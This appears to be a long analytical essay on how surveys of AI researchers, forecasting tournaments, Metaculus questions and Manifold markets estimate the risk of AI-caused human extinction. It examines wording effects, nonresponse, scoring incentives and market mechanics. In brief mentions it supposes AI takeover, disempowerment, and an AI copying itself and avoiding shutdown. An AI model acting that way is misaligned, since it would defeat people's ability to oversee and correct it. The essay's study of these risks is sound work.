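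The doubled median overstates the effect. The share of researchers giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but that crossed 50%, so the median jumped from one round number to the next.

The 100-year limit lowered the answers slightly, as it should. The drop may be small because researchers think most of the risk falls within the next century, or because many of them paid little attention to the deadline. We can't tell which from these results, because nobody saw both versions.

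Because respondents received randomly chosen versions of the question, the differences in their answers are good evidence that wording affects experts as well as the public. The differences don't show which wording produces answers closest to what researchers would say after careful thought, let alone to the true risk.

The gap between these three questions and the five-outcome question is even larger. "Extremely bad" should include extinction and severe disempowerment as well as other disasters, but its mean was only 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the narrower questions. Partition dependence could explain the direction of the gap, since it pulls answers towards 20% when there are five outcomes and towards 50% when the question is whether a single event will happen.

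But if everyone felt that pull equally, the medians would differ much more than they do. More likely, a minority gave very high answers to the direct questions, perhaps including people who write 50% when they have no idea. Some researchers may also have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad".

### Extremely bad outcomes other than extinction

As in the 2018 public survey, "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. A researcher could also have been thinking of a century of AI-driven wars, or a world where people survive but machines make every important decision. The direct questions don't separate these possibilities either, because they also cover permanent disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive.

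Grace counts this among the survey's main limitations. Some researchers mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace thinks literal extinction may be only a small part of the probability they gave. Grace also warns that "extinction" may suggest different causes from "disempowerment", so using one word for both could mislead people about what researchers fear.

Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes may be for extinction or permanent disempowerment, because direct questions about those outcomes got similar answers. But the answers are similar mainly in their medians, and if many people write 5% out of habit, two quite different questions could easily have the same median.

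In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming someone builds machines better than people at every task.

### Who takes the survey

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. One of them was Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that such surveys tend to attract people with less email to answer or a strong wish to be heard, "so more junior people". She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

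So many people didn't respond that a modest difference between their opinions and those of respondents could change the headline result. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 48% of nonrespondents would have given it at least that chance, the median for the whole group would have been below 5%.

AI Impacts tried to keep researchers' opinions from affecting who took part. It described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paid $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and sent at least four reminders. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but most had probably not yet reached the page that mentioned extinction.

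Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded. Mitchell was partly right about seniority, because researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But 59% of respondents with that many citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as in the whole sample. The share was lower, at 48%, among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

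The best evidence against a large bias comes from researchers who weren't very interested in the subject. Grace reports that those who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5% on the extinction questions. They are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn the world about AI. Those who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9%, but it's hard to know whether the thinking caused the worry or the other way around.

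Some critics also question the funding. AI Impacts has received money from organizations that support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. Much of the money goes to respondents, to reduce bias.

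Together, these checks make a very large bias unlikely, but they can't rule out a ten-point difference between the researchers who replied and those who didn't, because nobody knows what the nonrespondents think.

### Do researchers analyse the risk?

Dietterich also told Scientific American that most respondents probably don't perform "a careful risk analysis", and the survey doesn't ask them to back up their predictions. They could hardly have done so in 16 minutes, with many other forecasts to make. This criticism would apply even if everyone had replied. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

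The researchers' forecasts of AI progress support this criticism. In 2023, one group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group, asked about every *occupation* instead, gave a 50% chance only by 2116. The two events are very similar, but the answers are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers expected the first event in about 17 years when asked to name a year for a given probability, and in about 34 years when asked to give a probability for a given year.

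Estimates of small probabilities may be even less stable. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly, because those who have thought most about the subject give somewhat higher numbers.

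Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but thinks they are still worth having. People used to claim that nobody who works on AI worries about existential risk, and the surveys show that this is false. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and Grace would rather they used the guesses of many well-informed people than those of whoever is in charge. These are good reasons to run the survey, but much weaker reasons to treat 5% as a measurement of the risk itself.

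### An empty box and a list of percentages

Researchers who specialize in AI safety and strategy gave higher estimates in two small surveys published in 2021, though their results differ widely. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked respondents for a probability in *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021). Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had respondents choose the closest value from a list.

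| | Bensinger | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 | 75 |
| Answer format | Empty box | List of 33 percentages |
| Event | The future is drastically worse than it could have been, because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | An existential catastrophe due to AI |
| Median | 30% | 10% |
| Mean | 40% | 23% |

The list of answer options began at 0.0001% and included every whole number from 1% to 9%. It then rose in steps of five percentage points from 10% to 100%. This gave people fourteen choices below 10% but two above 90%.

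In the comments on the results, Bensinger argued that such a list leads people to think low answers are normal, because it makes fine distinctions between small risks and hardly any between large ones. The low values also came first, and Bensinger had to scroll through three pages to see figures as high as 65%, but doubted that the order mattered much. Schwarz's experiment on television viewing makes it plausible that people take answer options as a guide to what is normal.

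The direction of the gap supports Bensinger. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about a wider range of disasters, including deliberate misuse of AI and cases where AI was only a contributing cause, so their median should have been higher, but it was 20 points lower.

The size of the gap is harder to explain, because the middle value on the list is 20%. If people treat the middle of a list as normal, someone who thinks 30% might move down towards 20% and someone who thinks 5% might move up, but that can't turn a median of 30% into one of 10%. Either the list made people think that typical answers were well below its middle, or something else also lowered the result.

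One possible explanation for the gap is that a larger share of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI, which is known for its pessimism about AI. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in that survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. The five gave a mean of 80%, and without them Bensinger's mean falls from 40% to about 35%. Also excluding the 17 people who named no employer, some of whom may have worked at MIRI, lowers it to 28%, close to the other survey's 23%. But the median for this smaller group is still 26%, so MIRI's staff explain much of the gap in the means and little of the gap in the medians.

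The rest of the two samples also differed. Bensinger included people at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, while the other survey went to more small research groups and policy organizations. Some people may have taken Bensinger's survey after following an online discussion in which he argued that the risk was high, which could have influenced their answers.

The wording may matter too. An organizer of the other survey noted that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even though the two phrases should mean much the same. Some respondents may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, although its definition included futures in which humanity survives.

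Letting respondents write in their own probabilities doesn't always produce high estimates. AI Impacts also did this, and its medians for extinction or disempowerment were 5% and 10%. The people in Bensinger's survey had chosen to work on long-term questions about AI, often because they thought the dangers were serious, and that probably affected their answers more than the write-in format did.

Still, the list may have lowered some answers. One commenter remembered feeling uneasy about answering 65% in a similar survey in 2020, when respected colleagues would probably say 10%. The commenter answered 65% anyway, but others in that position might not, especially if the list made 10% look normal. The two surveys had 119 responses between them. If half of those people had answered the same question with the box and half with the list, the sample would probably have been large enough to detect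 a 20-point effect.

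## Forecasting tournaments and Metaculus

The researchers who took AI Impacts' 2023 survey spent about 16 minutes on it, and nobody will score their answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasters had four months to debate people who disagreed with them, and some financial incentives to be accurate. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

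### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Institute's research director describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams and everyone revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make further changes.

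All participants had to estimate the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for all causes together, and Karger gives the medians for AI.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
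|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 6% | 1% |

(The first two rows give the medians of the AI experts, and the last two those of all the experts.)

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thought extinction was if AI had already killed a tenth of humanity. The result is 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters. So the two groups disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

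Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't gloomier about every risk. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but they have no comparable record for AI, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

The experts had also volunteered to spend months on the subject. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Because the effective altruism movement focuses heavily on AI risk, some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect their different communities rather than their different levels of expertise.

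### Did anyone change their mind?

The organisers paid cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations were rated most useful by their teammates. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the debate had not materially changed either side's views.

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Ratio |
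|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5 | 12 |
| After the debate | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |

The gap in percentage points halved only because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters' median also fell slightly, moving further from the experts' initial median. It should have risen if the two groups had persuaded each other.

Even the fall in the experts' median forecast may not mean that many of them changed their minds, because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If five experts forecast 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two with the highest forecasts then leave, the median drops to 3%, although nobody has revised a forecast. Karger considers the dropouts a big problem for measuring changes of mind but not for the overall results, partly because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts. News about AI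 during the tournament could also have affected the experts' forecasts.

The debate may have been too shallow. Karger read many of the exchanges and found some excellent, while others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing". Former participants complained that replies could take more than a week and that written comments were a poor way to explore a complicated disagreement.

The Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger estimates that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the project. By the end, the two groups largely understood each other's arguments, but their forecasts were barely closer.

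They also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the argument. Even the best one was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they gave that finding only about a 1% chance by 2030.

The 250-fold disagreement between the two groups nearly disappeared when the Institute extended the deadline to 1,000 years and widened the range of outcomes. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI in that period, and the sceptics gave 30%. Besides extinction, the set included a fall of at least half in the human population together with a large drop in wellbeing. Many of the people who look unconcerned in a forecast for 2100 may expect the danger to come later.

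### What has happened since

By the time the Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

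Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how high they put the long-term risks, so the results give little reason to trust the experts more on extinction.

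The poor forecasts of AI progress still matter for anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress. The Institute's newer project, a panel that answers questions about AI every month, shows how much that assumption can affect the result. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, depending on how fast it advances by 2030. These are their medians from May and June 2026:

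| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 10% is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The two panels consist of different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. It does suggest that the choice of panelists can affect a forecast as much as four years of AI news.

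Superforecasters on the new panel gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The possible benefits in a later round, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, included a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

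Of the members of the public on the panel, 42% expected a positive impact, compared with 16% in Pew's February survey, which also covered the next 20 years. They answer detailed questions about AI every month, so they may know more about it than most people, or may have been more interested in it from the start.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

Participants in the 2022 tournament gave their forecasts as percentages. The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific. Their median estimates for human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

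The Institute then surveyed the same group again using a different format. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then gave the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after examples |
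|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate of extinction risk from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, that reduces the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. A government might reasonably spend heavily on prevention if it accepted the higher estimate, and almost nothing if it accepted the lower one.

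The same people answered in both formats, percentages first, so this wasn't a split-ballot experiment, and a difference between two groups is ruled out as the explanation. But the Forecasting Research Institute both switched to odds and added examples, so the results don't show which change had the larger effect. In the comments on the Institute's announcement, one reader suggested separating the two by giving some people rare events as percentages and others common events as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6).

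A follow-up gives some evidence that the examples influenced people's answers. When the Institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have been using whatever numbers were listed to mean "extremely unlikely". If so, 1 in 30 million is not a more considered estimate than 2%.

The answer format matters most for small probabilities. Going from 1% to one in a million lowers an answer by less than one percentage point but makes the probability 10,000 times smaller. Someone who answers in whole percentages can't express that difference, but on a 1-in-X scale it only takes four more zeros. The format matters little near 50%, where an error of one point changes the probability by a fiftieth and "50%" and "1 in 2" are both familiar.

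Most people also have little practice with such numbers. Karger mentioned Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When an interviewer asked her for the chance that AI causes human extinction, Khan, who wanted to be optimistic, said maybe 15%. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat very unlikely events as if they had no chance, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them, as a survey about extinction does.

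Examples can make estimates more accurate, though. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person answering one question, but it shows that examples of rare events don't always push people towards tiny numbers.

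As of September 2024, the Institute hadn't repeated the experiment with experts and superforecasters, so it's unclear how much the format would affect them. The effect is probably smaller than it was for the public, because they have more practice with probabilities and often have settled views. But even an effect a hundredth as large would cut the AI experts' 3% by a factor of 6,000, to 1 in 200,000.

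### Extinction on Metaculus

Metaculus's most active question on human survival is jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). In November 2025, its roughly 1,700 participants put the chance at 1%, the same as the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause. The question covers all causes, but forecasters listed an AI smarter than humans that wants to wipe out humanity as a major factor.

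Another Metaculus question covers only AI reducing the human population to below 5,000. Its 76 forecasters gave this a 2% chance by 2100. That is double the general question's figure for extinction from any cause, which should be at least as high, apart from the tiny difference between 5,000 survivors and none. The likely reason for the mismatch is that different people answered the two questions. Those who seek out a question about AI wiping out humanity may be more worried about it than the much larger crowd on the general question.

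The result also depends on how Metaculus combines forecasts. In an early version of will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), the median of 70 forecasters was 1%, but Metaculus also showed a mean of 13.2%. Reporting only the median hides the fact that some forecasters must have thought extinction was much more likely than 1%. The median later rose to 2%, with 142 forecasters.

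Some forecasters on Metaculus are AI systems. The page for the general extinction question gives a single total for people and machines, so readers can't tell whether the 1% includes AI forecasts. The distinction matters more now that AI systems forecast well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described the best ones as close behind top professionals, and in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported a statistical tie between teams of the ten best bots and ten professionals. But those contests used questions that resolved within months, and skill at them may not carry over to forecasting extinction. The Institute similarly learned little about tournament participants' views on long-term risk from their accuracy on short-run questions.

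### Multiplying the Ragnarök questions

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* also divides the subject into steps, with separate questions on whether a disaster will occur, what will cause it and how severe it will be. Most of these questions are conditional, so readers have to multiply the answers to get an overall probability.

| Step | Probability | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 35% | 413 | November 2025 |
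| If so, AI is the cause | 25% | 468 | June 2026 |
| If so, the population falls by at least 95% | 30% | 309 | September 2025 |

The chance that AI cuts the population by at least 95% is therefore

0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 2.6%

This is more than twice the forecast for extinction from any cause. The two forecasts are compatible because a 95% fall from eight billion would leave about 400 million people, more than now live in the United States. The survivors might rebuild civilization, live on in misery or die out.

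Metaculus also has a question about that last step. Forecasters estimate that if the population falls below 400 million by 2100, there is a 22% chance that humanity goes extinct within 20 years. Multiplying 2.6% by 22% gives about a 0.6% chance of extinction caused by AI, which is consistent with the 1% for all causes.

But the 22% covers any cause of the fall, and AI may be worse than most. A hostile AI might hunt down the survivors, whereas an asteroid impact would leave them facing hunger and cold. If the chance of extinction at that stage were 80% instead of 22%, the result would be 2.1%, close to the 2% on the question about AI reducing the population to below 5,000. Forecasters also seem to think that AI catastrophes are unusually severe. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), they gave a biological catastrophe only an 8% chance of killing 95% of humanity.

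Changing any forecast in the chain also changes the result. The Metaculus forecast for the severity of an AI catastrophe was 57% in December 2024 and had fallen to 30% by September 2025. Using the older figure would give a result of 5.0% instead of 2.6%. Forecasters disagreed widely in 2024, with the middle half of forecasts running from 24% to 88%. The question about extinction after a fall in population below 400 million had only 44 forecasters. An earlier version of its page showed 30%, with the middle half of forecasts between 6.5% and 60%.

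Multiplying medians can also produce a number that hardly anyone in the crowd believes. Suppose three people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and the chance that it would kill 95% of humanity:

| Person | Catastrophe | Kills 95%, if it happens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Cara | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| **Median** | **50%** | **50%** | **9%** |

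Multiplying the first two medians gives 25%, but the median person puts the combined chance at 9%. This could easily happen if the people who expect a catastrophe are mostly thinking of smaller ones. The problem is worse on Metaculus because different people forecast each step, which a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warned can make related forecasts fairly inconsistent.

An older comparison, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, found a much larger conflict. The direct forecast for extinction was then 0.3%, while the Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Part of that gap was justified, because such a fall might not lead to extinction. But even if only 22% of such falls did, the series would have implied a 2.7% chance of extinction, nine times the direct forecast. Metaculus's alternative forecast,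 which gave more weight to people with good track records, implied 3.66% for the fall and, under the same 22% assumption, about 0.8% for extinction.

The Metaculus chain is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. The 2022 superforecasters gave a 9% chance that any catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 35% on Metaculus. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the superforecasters gave 2.13%, while the first two steps of the chain give 8.8%. The two groups can therefore agree on 1% for extinction and still disagree about much more likely disasters.

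### Nobody left to keep score

A good scoring system makes honesty the best strategy. One simple version gives each forecast a penalty equal to the square of its error. If a forecaster reports a probability q for an event that they really think has probability p, they should expect a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance should expect a penalty of 0.09 if they report 10% and 0.10 if they report zero.

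But if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be there to hand out the penalty. The first part of the formula disappears, leaving

(1 − p)q²

Now the best report is zero, whatever the forecaster believes, because anyone alive to see the result will find that "no extinction" was correct. The same person should expect a penalty of 0.009 for honestly reporting 10%, and no penalty for reporting zero. Prediction markets have a similar problem, because nobody can collect their winnings after extinction.

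The scoring problem is weaker for the first steps of the Ragnarök chain. If a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, the survivors could still score the forecasts, and someone might be able to even if it killed 95%. A chain therefore limits the worst of the problem to its final step, in which the population falls from a few hundred million to zero.

Forecasters don't seem to answer zero just to improve their scores. The Metaculus forecast for extinction by 2100 has risen from 0.3% to 1%, although someone who cared only about their score should have stayed as low as possible. Most people forecasting today will be dead by 2100, so the reward is too distant to matter much. They may be more tempted to answer zero on the question about extinction five years after AGI, because it closes in 2036, when many of them can expect to see their scores.

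Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about whether the superforecasters or the experts had been right. The chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then is 99.62% if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is correct, and 97% if the experts' estimate of 3% is correct. Survival is therefore only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives this lack of timely feedback as a reason why ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to the subject.

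The Institute also asked participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would say, since it could check those predictions without waiting until 2100. In a separate experiment, about 1,500 members of the public forecast near-term events. One group had no reward for accuracy, another earned money for forecasts close to the truth, and a third earned money for forecasts close to those of a group of superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one.

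That is encouraging for near-term events. But if the superforecasters share a mistaken belief about AI, the method rewards people for repeating it. In the tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views also gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgment, or they may just have understood what the other participants thought.

The well-known 3% and 0.38% are participants' own estimates, which were not rewarded for accuracy, and don't come from this method. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* argued that at some point we have to trust people with good records to answer honestly without a reward. That seems reasonable, but honest estimates can still be wrong, and the superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within about two years.

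### Will the transition be "positive"?

Another Metaculus question, *Will there be a positive transition* (2020), asks whether the move to a world with AI radically smarter than people will go well. The forecast was 55% in January 2025 and 50.8% that April, with 423 forecasters. The middle half of the April forecasts ran from 22% to 75%. The question closes in 2300.

Metaculus forecasters gave extinction about a 1% chance and a positive transition only about even odds. These forecasts are compatible because the transition question runs for another 200 years, and a transition can go badly in many ways that leave people alive, such as a permanent dictatorship. Taken literally, the question also can't resolve "yes" if nobody ever builds an AI radically smarter than humans. The other 49% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity.

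Whether an outcome is "positive" is also much harder to judge than whether humanity has gone extinct. If AI cured most diseases but left people with no say over their future, forecasters who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether the outcome was positive.

The scoring problem pushes this forecast in the opposite direction. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a positive transition, 30% to a bad one that people survive and 20% to extinction. Their honest answer is 50%, but the forecast can be scored only if people survive. A positive transition makes up 50 of the 80 percentage points where they do, so answering 62.5% would get the best expected score. A forecaster who cared only about points would therefore make the future look safer on both questions, by understating the chance of extinction and overstating the chance of a positive transition.

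## Manifold's yes-or-no markets on human extinction

On Manifold, people bet play money on questions written by other users. By June 2026, 814 people had traded in its market "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100", and the price was 14%. Metaculus forecasters gave 2% on a similar question, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024). But nobody can collect winnings after extinction, so it's unclear how closely the Manifold price follows what traders believe.

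### The site and the market

According to Manifold's FAQ, new users get 1,000 units of the site's currency, mana, for free. They can buy more, but they can't turn mana into cash. For a time, selected markets also used a second currency that winners could exchange for dollars. In November 2026, Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* was still advertised as a free game using play money.

Anyone can create a market on Manifold, and its creator usually decides how it resolves. James Dillard created the extinction market, which has attracted about three times as many traders as Dillard's market on the 2026 NBA championship. The listing in Dillard, *Manifold Creator*, gives the extinction market's trading volume as "$4.2M", but this is presumably in mana, Manifold's play money.

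The price used to be higher. Stat Significant's *The AI Forecast*, apparently from 2023, reported a 25% market probability that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100. It didn't name the site, but the question was the same as Manifold's. By about early 2025, Manifold's price for that deadline was 12% or 13%.

Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That figure comes from questions that have resolved, but if humanity went extinct, no one would be left to resolve a market to "yes". A 4-point error also matters much more here than in an election, because a 1% risk could be estimated at 5%.

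### Other deadlines

*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared several Manifold markets on AI wiping out humanity. The prices in *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* are from about early 2025:

| Deadline | Price |
|---|---|
| 2030, Martin Randall's market | 5% |
| 2030, Eliezer Yudkowsky's market | 13% |
| 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 | 12–13% each |

A later deadline can't lower the probability, because a world where AI wipes out humanity before 2060 also counts for 2150. The prices are just about consistent with this, but they imply oddly little risk in later years. If Yudkowsky's market is accurate for 2030, there is almost no risk in the following 120 years. If Randall's is accurate, the risk is 7 or 8 points between 2030 and 2060 but at most 1 point over the next 90 years, so the yearly risk would have to fall at least 20-fold after 2060.

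Traders may believe this, because if superintelligence arrives before 2060 and humanity survives its arrival, the worst danger may be over. Or they may have paid little attention to the later dates. One user has created markets with deadlines as late as the year 3000, and hardly anyone has traded on them.

Another market put the chance of extinction at 32% if someone develops superintelligence by 2030. That fits with a 13% chance of extinction by 2150 only if the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is at most about 41%, since 32% of 41% is 13%. Forecasters at the time gave AGI about a 50% chance by 2030, and superintelligence is harder to achieve, so the two prices can be consistent.

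The two prices for 2030 are harder to explain. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI is very likely to cause extinction, and people who share that view may be more likely to find his market. The market's unusual rules, described below, may also affect its price.

### What a share is worth

Each share pays 1 mana if its side wins. At a price of 14%, a YES share costs 0.14 mana and a NO share costs 0.86.

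| | YES share | NO share |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| If AI wipes out humanity | 1, but nobody can collect it | 0 |
| If it doesn't | 0 | 1, in 2100 |
| Most it can be worth today if held to the end | 0 | about 0.03 |

A YES share is worthless to anyone who keeps it, even someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone. A NO share does pay out, but only after 74 years. At 5% interest, a certain payment of 1 mana in 74 years is worth

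1 / 1.05⁷⁴ ≈ 0.027

today. So a trader who was certain of humanity's survival, and could earn 5% elsewhere, shouldn't pay more than about 0.03 mana for a NO share. At 0.86, the return is 16% over the whole period, or 0.2% a year.

If everyone planned to hold their shares until 2100 and wanted a 5% return, nobody would buy NO until the price of YES had risen to about 97%, and nobody would buy YES. The actual YES price of 14% must therefore come from people with other reasons to trade.

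### Borrowing against a bet

Waiting costs less than this calculation suggests, partly because traders can get loans. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes an arrangement in which Manifold lends traders 1% of their remaining locked-up stake every day, interest-free, and they repay the loan when the market resolves. After a year, a trader has borrowed back about 97% of the stake and can bet it on something else.

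For a 2100 market, this makes a big difference. With 5% interest, the short wait for the loans costs about 1.3% of the stake. If c is the price of a NO share, a trader who is certain of survival breaks even when that cost equals today's value of the final profit:

0.013c = 0.027(1 − c)

This gives c ≈ 0.67, so with loans this trader would pay up to 0.67 mana instead of 0.03. That is still less than the actual price of 0.86. A more patient trader, who wanted a return of only 1% a year, could pay up to 0.99.

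These figures assume that Manifold lends without limits. Under Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), a trader's total loans can't exceed their net worth, and loans on any one market can't exceed 5% of it. One user pointed out in the comments that anyone who expects to reach the total limit is better off putting their mana into markets that will end soon.

Manifold also offers larger loans at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year. These loans are useless for a bet on 2100, because a trader who borrowed 1 mana until then would owe about 3,300 mana.

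Paying interest on bets would deal with the wait more directly, as *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argued. Manifold began paying 5% a year in January 2026 but soon stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest.

### Selling before the end

Traders can sell their shares before 2100, so their returns can depend on what other traders will pay later. For example, someone who buys 1,000 YES shares at 14% pays about 140 mana. If the price rises to 20%, they can sell for about 200 mana, ignoring the effect of their own trades on the price.

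Traders' beliefs about extinction can still affect how they trade. Those who expect AI to become steadily more dangerous probably also expect alarming news, which would push the price up while they can still sell. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone without warning has no reason to buy, however likely they think that is.

Yudkowsky's market asks about extinction before 2030, but he planned to cancel it at the start of 2027 and return everyone's mana. Until then, any profit or loss counts towards a trader's wealth on the site, so YES holders can benefit by selling their shares after the price rises, without waiting for an event they wouldn't survive. The higher price in this market, 13% instead of 5%, could be because ordinary markets discourage people from betting on YES, or because Yudkowsky's readers are more worried than other traders.

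Traders would normally close such a gap by buying YES in the market where it is cheaper and NO in the other. That doesn't work here because NO shares in Yudkowsky's market will end in a refund instead of a payout, so the gap can persist.

### Does play money matter?

Because Manifold uses play money, users can ignore all of this and lose only some standing on the website. They can spend 50 mana to register an opinion about human extinction, which helps explain why anyone buys shares that are worth so little in theory.

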